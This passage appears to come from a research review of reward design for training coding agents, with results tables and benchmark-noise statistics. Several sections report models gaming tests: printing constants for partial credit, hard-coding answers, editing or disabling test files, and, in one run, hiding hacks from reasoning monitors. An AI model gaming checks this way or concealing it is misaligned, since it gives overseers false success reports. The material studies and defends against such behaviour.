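Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the model has repaired so far, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that it has broken. The fixed penalty of 0.1 ensures that breaking even one old test out of a thousand noticeably lowers the reward. A second sandbox repeats each edit and runs the tests while the model keeps working. This added only about two seconds to an attempt in which the model spent more than five minutes generating text.

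The total potential is 0.05 times navigation plus 0.2 times verification, and each step's reward is the change it causes in that total. Because a good edit often depends on an earlier search, earlier steps also receive 20% of each later change, multiplied by 0.9 for every step in between. The table shows an imaginary attempt at an issue with two relevant files, four fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests.

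| Step | Navigation | Verification | Step reward | With backward credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search lists both files | 0.2 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.044 |
| The model reads one file | 0.6 | 0 | +0.020 | +0.054 |
| An edit repairs 2 tests and breaks 10 | 0.6 | 0.35 | +0.070 | +0.093 |
| An edit repairs everything | 0.6 | 1 | +0.130 | +0.130 |

The trainer adds this credit to the RLOO advantage for the whole attempt, which can range from −1 to 1, so the final result usually outweighs the credit. The design borrows from potential-based shaping, but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it because the trainer never subtracts the accumulated potential at the end.

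The developers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 issues and compared the method with several alternatives, including *SWE-TRACE* (2026), in which a language model scores each attempt against a checklist written for the issue.

| Training | Verified | Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO, final result | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| Checklist scores | 60.5 | 36.6 | 117.3 |
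| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |
| – without navigation or verification | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |
| – without verification | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| – without navigation | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| – without backward credit | 61.4 | 38.3 | 94.4 |

(Percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, averaged over four attempts.)

The fairest comparison is between SWE-MILE and a version of it without the verification and navigation potentials. SWE-MILE scores 4.4 points higher on Verified and 4.6 points higher on Pro. The verification potential contributes more than the navigation potential, and together they add slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. SWE-MILE also kept attempts short, whereas training on the final result alone made them more than 40% longer.

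These gains came only from issues that some attempts solved and others failed, because the trainer discards any group in which all the attempts succeed or all fail, as dynamic sampling does with a binary reward. The step rewards therefore only separate good steps from bad ones in groups where a binary reward would already give a signal. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, instead keep the binary reward. When a group mostly fails, they start some attempts partway through an earlier success, which brings the group closer to an even mix of passes and failures.

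The comparison also changed the final reward, in addition to the step rewards. In the full method, an attempt that fixes the issue but reaches the limit without submitting gets a final reward equal to the fraction of its turns used by the time the fix was complete. For example, an attempt that completes the fix at turn 50 of 200 gets 0.25. The version without potentials gives every such attempt 0.6. The full method's rule may explain some of the shorter attempts, and perhaps some of the higher scores.

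SWE-MILE also uses the relevant files and the test results midway through an attempt, which training on the final result does not. This information is not enough by itself. The GiGPO baseline used the same test counts and file records to find matching situations in different attempts, but scored only 58.4 on Verified, about the same as GRPO.

### Step credit from final results

The clearest evidence that credit matters more than intermediate reward comes from a method that has no intermediate reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, pick up to four steps in an attempt where the model was uncertain, favoring edits over passive reading. For each one, they restore the repository to its state just before the step, have the model take a different action, and let it continue to the end. The advantage of the original step is

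A = (final result of the original attempt) − (final result of the alternative)

If the original attempt succeeded and the alternative failed, the step gets +1. If both succeeded or both failed, it gets 0. All other steps keep the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method resolved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three training runs. GRPO resolved 36.4% with the same number of ordinary attempts and 36.7% when it ran for as long as the replay method, so the extra computing time doesn't explain the gap. A smaller experiment used the same replays to replace failed endings with better ones instead of assigning credit. This scored 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for credit assignment and 33.3% for GRPO, so most of the benefit came from judging steps rather than from finding more solutions.

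The five-point gain is about as large as SWE-MILE's, although the models and training data differ. The gain depends on restoring a repository with little compute. When the researchers assumed that replays took four times as much compute, the advantage over GRPO disappeared. Intermediate scores may still help, since combining the replays with SWE-TRACE's checklist scores raised the result to 44.9%.

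Where the credit goes matters as well as how much there is. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a score of 39.6% on 270 held-out Verified issues with a reward for correctness alone, and 43.0% after adding a verification score and credit for individual tokens. Shuffling the credit among tokens, with the total unchanged, lowered the score to 40.0%. This agrees with BOOSTAPR, where dividing a patch's score equally among all tokens was no better than not dividing it.

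### Learning from a failed patch

Another way to get more from the final test result is to show it to the model. After a failed patch, *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu et al., 2026) restores the repository and has the model try again with the failed patch and the test output in its prompt. Because each retry is a complete attempt from clean code, μCode's argument does apply here.

Each attempt keeps its own binary reward, so a model that fails and then succeeds gets 0 for the first attempt and 1 for the second. First attempts and retries at the same issue form one comparison group. Giving both attempts the final result would reinforce the rejected patch. When Liufu and colleagues tried this, the share of issues solved within two attempts fell from 54.8% to 51.8%, though they ran the evaluation only once.

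| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | First attempt | Within two attempts | Failures repaired on retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 36.3 | 11.6 |
| GRPO | 38.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| Retries that see only the issue | 40.4 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| FC-SWE | 41.7 | 52.8 | 19.0 |

(Percentages on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs of the evaluation. All models see the failed patch and test output on a retry.)

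FC-SWE trains on up to twice as many attempts per step as GRPO. The third row controls for this with retries prompted with only the issue. About half of the gain on first attempts remains in that row, but the gain within two attempts disappears. All three training methods use a binary reward, so most of the improvement in recovery comes from the extra information in the retry prompt. During evaluation, the model also receives the output of the benchmark's own tests between attempts, which makes 52.8% easier to reach than it would be under an ordinary pass@2.

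As with RLEF, the model had to learn to use this feedback. Before training, it repaired 11.6% of failures when given feedback, fewer than the 13.7% it repaired with a fresh second attempt. After FC-SWE training, it repaired 19.0% with feedback and 17.0% with a fresh attempt.

The reward in FC-SWE doesn't depend only on outcomes, though. Both FC-SWE and the GRPO baseline penalise malformed tool calls immediately, as RLEF does for invalid code and SWE-MILE does for invalid output. In a version of FC-SWE that shared rewards between attempts, removing this penalty made the success rate in training drop from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps. A small step-level penalty for actions that can't run may therefore be the one intermediate signal that long tasks need, at least in some set-ups.

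### A graded reward for writing bugs

Graded feedback made almost no difference in Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model plants bugs in real codebases and then repairs them. Unlike the earlier SWE-RL, which rewarded similarity to a human patch, this system rewards the repair role with +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The bug-writing role gets a graded reward that depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

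- −1 if the bug fails basic checks, for example because no test detects it
- −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeds or every one fails
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

The reward is about 0.78 for a bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts and 0.1 for a bug that it repairs half the time. Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A simpler reward of +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one worked nearly as well.

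They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy and gives too little information about what makes a bug hard. With eight attempts per group, for example, a bug that the model can repair 5% of the time would go unrepaired in 66% of groups and earn −0.8. In most of the other groups, it would earn 0.78. The experiment gave the graded score to finished bugs, not to the steps of fixing one, so it doesn't test intermediate rewards for repair.

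## Do graded rewards invite more exploitation than all-or-nothing ones?

Graded rewards give a model more ways to earn credit without solving the problem, but models also exploit all-or-nothing rewards when the tests have gaps. One model learned to print a constant because any program that ran earned a fifth of the full reward. Another, trained on a pass-or-fail test that it could edit, ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts. None of the studies behind these results counted exploits under both kinds of reward on the same tasks, so they don't establish which kind leads to more exploitation.

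### Credit for any program that runs

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used a binary reward. In one experiment, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-4B twice with this reward to solve Codeforces problems in Lua.

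| Reward for a wrong answer | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Codeforces test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (three runs) | 23.00, 21.58, 19.87 | 24.76 (first run only) |
| 0.2 (two runs) | 18.57, 20.16 | 13.33, 15.62 |

(Pass@1 in percent, counting only full passes.)

On the 105 Codeforces test problems, the average number solved fell from 26 to 14 in one run with partial credit and to 16 in the other. On LiveCodeBench, one of these two runs scored within the range of the binary runs, so only the Codeforces drop is clear. The habit may have persisted most on problems that resembled the training set.

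During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full passes. In the outputs the researchers inspected, the model often called its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that didn't address the problem, such as one that printed 0.

For example, suppose that in a group of 32 programs, the size that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used, one is a full pass, 15 run but print wrong answers, and 16 crash. Under the graded reward, GRPO gives the full pass an advantage of +4.7 and each of the 15 wrong programs +0.4. The wrong programs together get +6.1, which is most of the positive advantage. If the group contains no full pass, they get all of it. Under the binary reward, the full pass would get +5.6 and every other program −0.2.

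A program that prints a constant earns 0.2 on every problem. It therefore beats a serious attempt that has less than a 20% chance of a full pass and otherwise earns nothing. But a serious attempt that runs and prints a wrong answer earns the 0.2 as well, so it does worse than the constant only when it crashes or times out. Let p be its chance of a full pass and c its chance of crashing or timing out. Its average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − c), which exceeds 0.2 only if

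p > c / 4

If serious attempts crash 40% of the time, the model needs a full pass more than 10% of the time to make them worthwhile. If they never crash, the model loses nothing by trying. The danger is therefore greatest in a language that the model barely knows. Before training, about 55% of Qwen3-4B's OCaml programs had syntax errors, so it would have needed a success rate of at least 14%, and it solved about 1% of the problems. (The experiment with partial credit covered only Lua.)

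Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which most of the prompts include as examples. This time the model tended to hard-code the expected answers. They kept the binary reward for their main runs.

An ordinary pass-rate reward is harder to exploit because a program that always returns the same answer earns credit only on tests that expect that answer. It's still vulnerable on yes-or-no problems, as with the factory programs that rejected every tape, and in software repair, where most tests pass before the model has changed anything. The risk seems smaller on varied contest problems, since most of Li and colleagues' pass-rate runs matched their binary runs at pass@1.

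The risk of exploitation depends on how much reward a program can get without addressing the problem. DiffuCoder's drop under the syntax reward fits this pattern, because code can parse without doing anything useful. The slow matrix program that passed 84% of its tests is different, because it was a real attempt that used the wrong method.

### Full reward from a flawed test

A binary reward gives full credit to any program that gets past the tests and none to a program that fails them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task to measure how often models exploit this. The model must combine a set of numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file that holds the problem and its answer and the file that holds the test, so it can pass by finding a correct expression or by tampering with the files.

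The training reward was 1 if the test passed and 0 if it failed, plus a basic formatting reward. A separate check, not used in training, determined whether the expression solved the original problem.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to tamper, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. They then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. All the solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% (fewer than 200) had passed by tampering. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 96% of its attempts. Llama 3.1-8B almost never did, although it was fine-tuned on the same examples.

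Under a binary reward, an exploit that earns 1 on every problem earns more on average than honest attempts do, unless they always succeed. The 0.2 credit that *Agnostics* gives programs for running exceeds the average reward for honest attempts only when their chance of success is low. Once a model has found a way past the test, a binary reward can therefore encourage cheating more strongly than partial credit for running does.

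But the model has to find the exploit first, because training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears in a rollout. This is probably why so few examples made such a difference. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of tampered solutions in a fixed-size fine-tuning set from 5% to 20%, three smaller models started tampering later at 5% than at higher shares.

The examples also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to tamper without examples changed the problem's target.

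The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, with some tests visible to the model, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. These solutions copied answers from the visible tests, a different exploit from the one the model had practised. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

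### Weak tests and impossible tasks

A model can exploit weak tests without access to the test files. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset whose tests accept many wrong programs.

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.9 | 57.2 |
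| 10,000 chosen at random | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 after filtering | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| 10,000 after filtering, with stronger tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |

(Pass@1 in percent. The average covers LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.)

With the random problems, the average reward quickly approached 1, so most groups provided almost no training signal and the model hardly changed. The average result fell by half a point, which suggests stalled learning more than harm. The filter removed easy problems as well as problems with few tests, so test quality alone doesn't explain its effect. In the last two rows, which are the better comparison, stronger tests added 1.1 points to the average and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench.

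These wrong programs may have been ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) identifies deliberate exploitation more clearly. It changes the tests in coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so that no correct solution can pass. Any program that passes must have exploited the tests. Frontier models often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. Khalifa and colleagues cite cheating rates of up to 76%.

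Training can raise these rates sharply. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for 50 steps on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. In some tasks, the model could see the tests that determined its reward, and sometimes edit them. Its hack rate on the LiveCodeBench part of *ImpossibleBench* rose from 3% to 38%, even though the prompt told it to stop and report any test that contradicted the task.

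The same training also led to hacking in two versions of the model that had first learned to follow a written set of rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. Their hack rates reached 52% and 13%, but repeat runs varied so much that this difference doesn't show that one set of rules worked better.

### Does partial credit make tampering more tempting?

A program that passes every test by cheating gets full reward under both binary and pass-rate schemes. The pass-rate scheme also gives partial credit to a program that cheats on only some of the tests. This suggests that graded rewards should lead to more exploitation, which is partly why developers such as NVIDIA have chosen strict binary rewards.

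But partial credit can also reduce what a model gains by tampering. Suppose programs that don't tamper always pass 80% of the tests for a hard problem. Tampering then raises the pass-rate reward from 0.8 to 1, but the binary reward from 0 to 1. If one program in a group of 16 tampers, subtracting the group's mean reward gives it an advantage of 0.19 under the pass-rate reward and 0.94 under the binary reward.

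GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference and gives the tampering program an advantage of +3.87 under both rewards. In real groups, honest programs pass different shares of the tests, so the pass-rate reward would usually give the tampering program a somewhat smaller advantage. But this doesn't establish a general rule about which reward encourages more cheating.

*Agnostics* comes closest to a direct comparison because it used both rewards on the same problems, but it reports full-pass scores and descriptions of exploits, not hack rates. Khalifa and colleagues and Khursheed and colleagues measured hack rates, but neither team compared a binary reward with partial credit for failed tests.

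The result of such a comparison could also depend on how exploits are measured. *ImpossibleBench* counts an exploit only if the program passes the altered tests. A model that had learned to print a constant to earn a reward of 0.2 would fail those tests, so its exploit would not be counted.

### Limiting partial credit

Developers can prevent easy credit by giving intermediate rewards only to programs that pass every test, as Fan and colleagues did with their reasoning score. But groups in which every program fails still give no signal, and these are the groups where developers most want partial credit.

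Smaller partial credit is a compromise. If a program that merely runs earns 0.2, a serious attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of a full pass is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. If such a program earns 0.02, the threshold drops to about a fiftieth. But GRPO weakens this protection too, because in a group with no full pass, dividing by the standard deviation gives a credit of 0.02 the same advantages as one of 0.2. A designer who relies on small credits should therefore leave out that division.

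### Protecting and strengthening the tests

Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping tests in read-only files so that the model can't tamper with them. As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained their two rule-following models on bug-fixing tasks in which the trainer restored the original tests before grading. The hack rates on the LiveCodeBench tasks were then 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training on the exploitable tasks. The bug-fixing tasks also differed in other ways, and each control was a single run, so restoring the tests may not explain the whole difference.

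Hiding the tests also stops a model from copying their answers, but a model that repairs software needs to see some tests. Splitting them into public and private sets, as RLEF did, solves this problem but requires enough tests for both sets. Hiding the tests would not have stopped the draft programs in *Agnostics* from earning credit, since they earned it without passing any test.

Stronger tests can catch more wrong programs. In Themis, a language model writes one program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits and another that generates inputs. Running a reference solution on the valid inputs gives the expected outputs. The tests made with DeepSeek-R1 caught 95.6% of a collection of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests in TACO. Reducing the new tests to about 20 per problem to save computing time lowered the rate only to 94.7%.

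A difference of about five percentage points matters on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong. Suppose one program in ten is correct. If the tests catch 89.3% of the wrong ones, about half of the programs that earn the full reward are wrong. If they catch 94.7%, about a third are wrong.

Training on TACO with the new tests gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct an average of 59.4, against 57.9 with the original tests. The method needs a correct reference solution for every problem, and even DeepSeek-R1 failed to produce usable tests for 8% of the problems. Ye and colleagues also measured how well the tests detect wrong programs by using ones that language models wrote for that evaluation. A model that trains against a fixed set of tests for hundreds of steps may find gaps that those programs don't reveal.

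### Detecting and penalising exploits

Developers can also have another model look for exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 synthetic coding sessions, of which 249 contained no exploits. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each session separately and 63% when it could compare several at once, much as group-relative training compares rollouts. The higher score was the best of any model in the January 2026 test.

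These percentages are macro F1 scores, which reflect both missed exploits and false alarms, so 63% isn't the share of exploits that the model caught. Random guessing would score about 50%, because about half the sessions contain exploits. The sessions were meant to be hard to judge, and newer models may do better.

Detection worked better when more of the sessions in the group were honest. This is a drawback in training, because a model that has learned to cheat may do so in nearly every rollout, leaving few honest ones for comparison.

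More obvious exploits are easier to catch. Khursheed and colleagues set their detectors to flag 2% of honest passes, and at that setting the detectors caught most exploits on the LiveCodeBench tasks. The weakest detector, which had no access to the models' reasoning, caught 86% of the exploits by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of those by the rule-following models.

When cheating is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest programs than cheating ones. If 1% of passing programs cheat, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags about 2% of the honest programs, about seven in ten flagged programs are honest.

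Khalifa and colleagues could detect tampering exactly by comparing the files before and after, so they tested penalising it during training. They subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a tampered pass. All three penalties kept the tampering rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, and its real success rate kept improving. Larger penalties worked better, as one would expect, because a tampered pass still earned between 0.25 and 0.75. This partial credit for cheating exceeds the expected reward of an honest attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

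Their other remedies had different costs:

- Instructions not to touch the tests also reduced tampering, but the stricter version brought the model's real success rate down to zero and the milder one left it near 40%.
- Removing the tampered solutions before fine-tuning kept tampering near zero and gave the highest real success rate, about 78%. It requires an exact check of every solution, but only once, before training starts.

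Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also teach it to hide its exploits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

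If those features are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model leave more hacks unmentioned. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

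## How far can the benchmark comparisons be trusted?

Most of the reported gaps between rewards are one to three points, and a single pair of training runs can't reliably establish a gap that small. Chance affects which problems are in the test set, which programs the model writes for them, and how each training run turns out. The tests also accept some wrong programs. A few results are too large for chance to explain, such as the puzzle-solving model that went from no full passes to nearly 100%, but chance could explain most of the differences between binary and pass-rate rewards.

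### Error from problems and samples

Li and colleagues' distilled model solved 33.5% of 175 LiveCodeBench problems after training with the binary reward and GRPO. With one program per problem, the standard error of that score, meaning the typical size of its random error, would be

√(0.335 × 0.665 / 175) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 points. If two such models took separate sets of 175 problems, their scores would have to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

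Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, and prediction noise comes from the different programs that a model writes for the same problem. Their variances add up to the total. Sampling 16 programs per problem divides the prediction variance by 16 but leaves the data noise unchanged. Testing both models on the same problems reduces the data noise, because a problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other:

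Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one sample per problem, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score. The data noise that remains after averaging over samples depends on how alike the models are. Its standard error was typically less than half that of the prediction noise for finished models on a mathematics benchmark, and about a sixth of it for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The table applies these ratios to test sets like those in the reward comparisons.

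| Test set and typical score | Separate problems, one sample | Same problems, one sample | Same problems, several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 LiveCodeBench problems, 33.5% | 9.9 | 7.0 | 2.1–3.9 (16 samples) |
| Li and colleagues' full 403 problems, 41% | 6.8 | 4.8 | 1.4–2.7 (16 samples) |
| 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, 40% | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.3–3.0 (4 samples) |

(Approximate gap, in percentage points, that chance would exceed only 5% of the time.)

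Li and colleagues tested both models in each pair on the same 403 problems with 16 samples, so the last column applies to their pass@1 scores. Qwen3-4B's loss of 2.2 points with the pass-rate reward falls inside the uncertain range, and the other three gaps are far below it. Results also differed between the two parts of the test set. Under RLOO, the pass-rate reward gained 1.0 point on LiveCodeBench and lost 1.0 on LeetCodeDataset, so a study that used only one of them would have reported a small gain or a small loss.

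Averaging doesn't make the pass@16 scores more reliable, because the 16 programs for each problem produce a single yes or no. A sign test, which counts only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't, is more useful here. For the distilled model under GRPO, these problems split 15 to 8 in favor of the binary reward, and a split at least that uneven would occur 21% of the time by chance. The binary reward had the higher pass@16 score in all four pairs, but four independent pairs would all agree by chance one time in eight, and these pairs aren't independent because they share test problems.

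### Training the same model again

These calculations test whether two particular models differ. A claim about rewards is broader because it also predicts the results of future training runs that use them. In one of Wang's examples, two runs start from the same checkpoint, and one stays ahead on SWE-bench Verified throughout training. The paired difference is 1.7 standard errors with one sample per issue, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. The second figure is strong evidence that one trained model is better, but the order could still change if the runs were repeated with another random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

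Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for code on how much scores vary between training runs. Three of their Qwen3-4B runs on Lua have the same listed settings, and the resulting models scored 19.87%, 21.58% and 23.00% on the same 499 LiveCodeBench problems. With 20 samples per problem, sampling adds an error of at most 0.4 points to each score, so most of the 3.1-point spread must come from training.

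Some of the difference in scores may come from the training data. The researchers say they tried settings on "a previous version" of their dataset, but they don't specify whether the two lower-scoring runs used it. The 23.00 run is their released model, which used the final version. That score is also the highest of the 16 runs they list, so it probably slightly overstates the method's performance.

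The researchers also repeated four other combinations of group size and temperature three or four times each. The pooled standard deviation within the five settings is about 0.9 points per run, or 0.8 without the released model. With that much variation, two runs with the same reward would differ by more than 2 to 2.5 points about one time in twenty, even with a perfect test set.

Studies of mathematics training report a similar pattern:

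- In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six benchmarks, but ranged from 24.2% to 26.5% on the 2024 AIME exam alone.
- *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method using three seeds. GRPO had the higher pass@1 with two seeds and the new method with the third. At pass@256, the new method led by 2.3 to 4.4 points every time.
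- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns supervised fine-tuning, found that retraining moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests.

Using the same seeds for both methods can remove some of this noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did this when comparing GRPO with a new method on mathematics problems. For the smaller model, each method's scores varied by about half a point between seeds, but the new method's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Three matched pairs with such similar gains are better evidence than one pair with a larger gain.

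Few of the reward comparisons for code repeated their training runs. BOOSTAPR and the counterfactual replay experiment did, with three runs each, so their gains from step-level or line-level credit are better supported than most results for pass-rate rewards.

### Differences other than the reward

Running more seeds would not remove a bias that affects every run. The most likely source of such a bias is the stopping point, because a short experiment favors whichever reward leads to faster learning. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score adds another bias, because a run with noisier scores is more likely to reach a high one by chance.

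Settings can also favor one reward. For example, GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems to favor the pass rate early in training. Li and colleagues kept all settings fixed, which isolates the effect of the reward and is better than tuning only the new method, but doesn't give each reward the settings that suit it best.

The starting model limits what a comparison can show. A distilled model can solve many training problems from the beginning, so partial credit is less necessary. Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' binary-reward recipe improved Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters, but it didn't improve Qwen3-1.7B or Llama 3.2 3B. They suggest the problems were too hard for models of that size. A comparison on those two models might have shown that partial credit was essential, or that neither reward worked.

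Training and test problems also often come from the same source, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Separating them by date keeps the same problem from appearing in both sets, but a shortcut that works on the kind of tests one collection tends to use can still raise both the training reward and the final score. Li and colleagues leave open how the rewards would compare in software repair.

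### Wrong programs that pass

Even a statistically sound comparison measures the wrong thing if the tests accept wrong programs. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks for coding agents. For each solution, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote tests for those the solution seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the audited solution failed it. A second agent then checked that the task description called for the tested behavior.

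| Benchmark | Passing solutions audited | Judged wrong | Score before audit | Score after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

(DeepSWE here is a set of 113 tasks, not the agent of the same name. The other two benchmarks contributed only 83 passing solutions.)

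One SWE-bench Pro task asked for a music server to store the paths of album images. The audited patch collected the image names but never created the database column to hold them. It passed because the only graded test checked the names in memory. In another task, a function had to report how many records failed to move. The patch always returned 1 when there was a conflict, and the official test didn't catch the error because it contained exactly one conflict.

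The overall figure of 34.4% comes mostly from DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the solutions the audit rejected. The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is more relevant to reward comparisons, since many use that benchmark. The corrected scores may be too low, because the audit covered only passing solutions and so didn't restore correct ones that the official tests had wrongly rejected.

Deciding what a task requires takes some judgment. Yao and colleagues also tried a version of the audit that takes less work because it reuses tests across different solutions to the same task, and the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. The examples with replayable tests are convincing, but the exact percentages depend on how the auditor reads the task.

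These errors could favor either reward. A model trained on the pass rate may write more programs that are almost right, which incomplete tests are more likely to accept than badly wrong ones. A model trained on the binary reward may learn to exploit gaps in its training tests, which would also raise its score if the evaluation tests have the same gaps. Suppose two models each solve 40% of problems correctly. If the tests accept 5% of one model's wrong programs and 10% of the other's, the measured scores are 43% and 46%. The models are equally good, but their scores differ by 3 points, which is as large as most of the reported effects. The audit covered frontier models, so it doesn't show which reward benefits more from these errors.

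### Benchmarks with room left

A benchmark can separate two methods only if they solve different problems, which becomes rare as scores approach the maximum. The 80.5% on SWE-bench Verified came from GPT-5.6 with a simple harness. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination (models had seen benchmark material in training). It recommends SWE-bench Pro, where scores are further from the maximum, but Pro's tests accepted a much larger share of wrong solutions in the audit.

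Saturation is less of a problem for reward experiments, which mostly use smaller models. These models usually score between 30% and 65% on SWE-bench Verified, so hundreds of issues can still separate two methods. The effect of contamination also partly cancels out when both methods are trained from the same starting model. LiveCodeBench remains useful for the same reason, especially its newer releases. Fu and colleagues' best model scored about nine points lower on v6 than on v5.

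Harder benchmarks exist for frontier models. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a basic solve rate of 62.1% for a newly added model on Senior SWE-Bench. The best score in September on Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private company code, was 38.8%. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so its data noise could be as large as 15 points no matter how many times each model attempts them.

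Scores from different papers are a poor basis for comparing rewards on any of these benchmarks. When Epoch AI improved the scaffolding, environments and token limits in its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation in February 2026, the models' scores rose significantly without further training.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would compare three rewards: the binary reward, the pass rate, and the pass rate plus a bonus for a full pass. It would test each reward with and without division by the standard deviation, using the same starting model, training problems and tests in all six conditions. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with a larger model, and with one that had not been trained on a stronger model's solutions.

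If scores vary by 0.9 points between runs with different seeds, an experiment needs four or five runs per condition to detect a true 2-point difference 80% of the time, and about 13 to detect a 1-point difference as reliably. Using the same seeds in every condition could reduce the number of runs needed. With five seeds, the six conditions need 30 runs, or about 24 million programs at the scale of Li and colleagues' experiments.

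Every run would get the same total compute, including the time spent running tests, because the rewards need different amounts of testing and sampling. Training would stop, under a rule fixed in advance, when the number of programs passing every test on a separate validation set stopped improving. The researchers would publish the whole learning curve so that readers could distinguish faster early learning from better final performance.

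To measure the starting success rate, the researchers would have the model write about 1,000 programs for every training and test problem before training, then group the problems by how many of those programs were full passes. The lowest groups should cover narrow ranges of success rates, because a binary reward can work even when the starting rate is very low. In Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' Fortran experiment, only 0.09% of the starting model's programs were correct, and the binary reward still raised its LiveCodeBench score from about 0% to 15%. Some problems that the model can occasionally solve would land in the zero group by chance, so the researchers should compare the rewards within each group instead of counting every later success as a gain.

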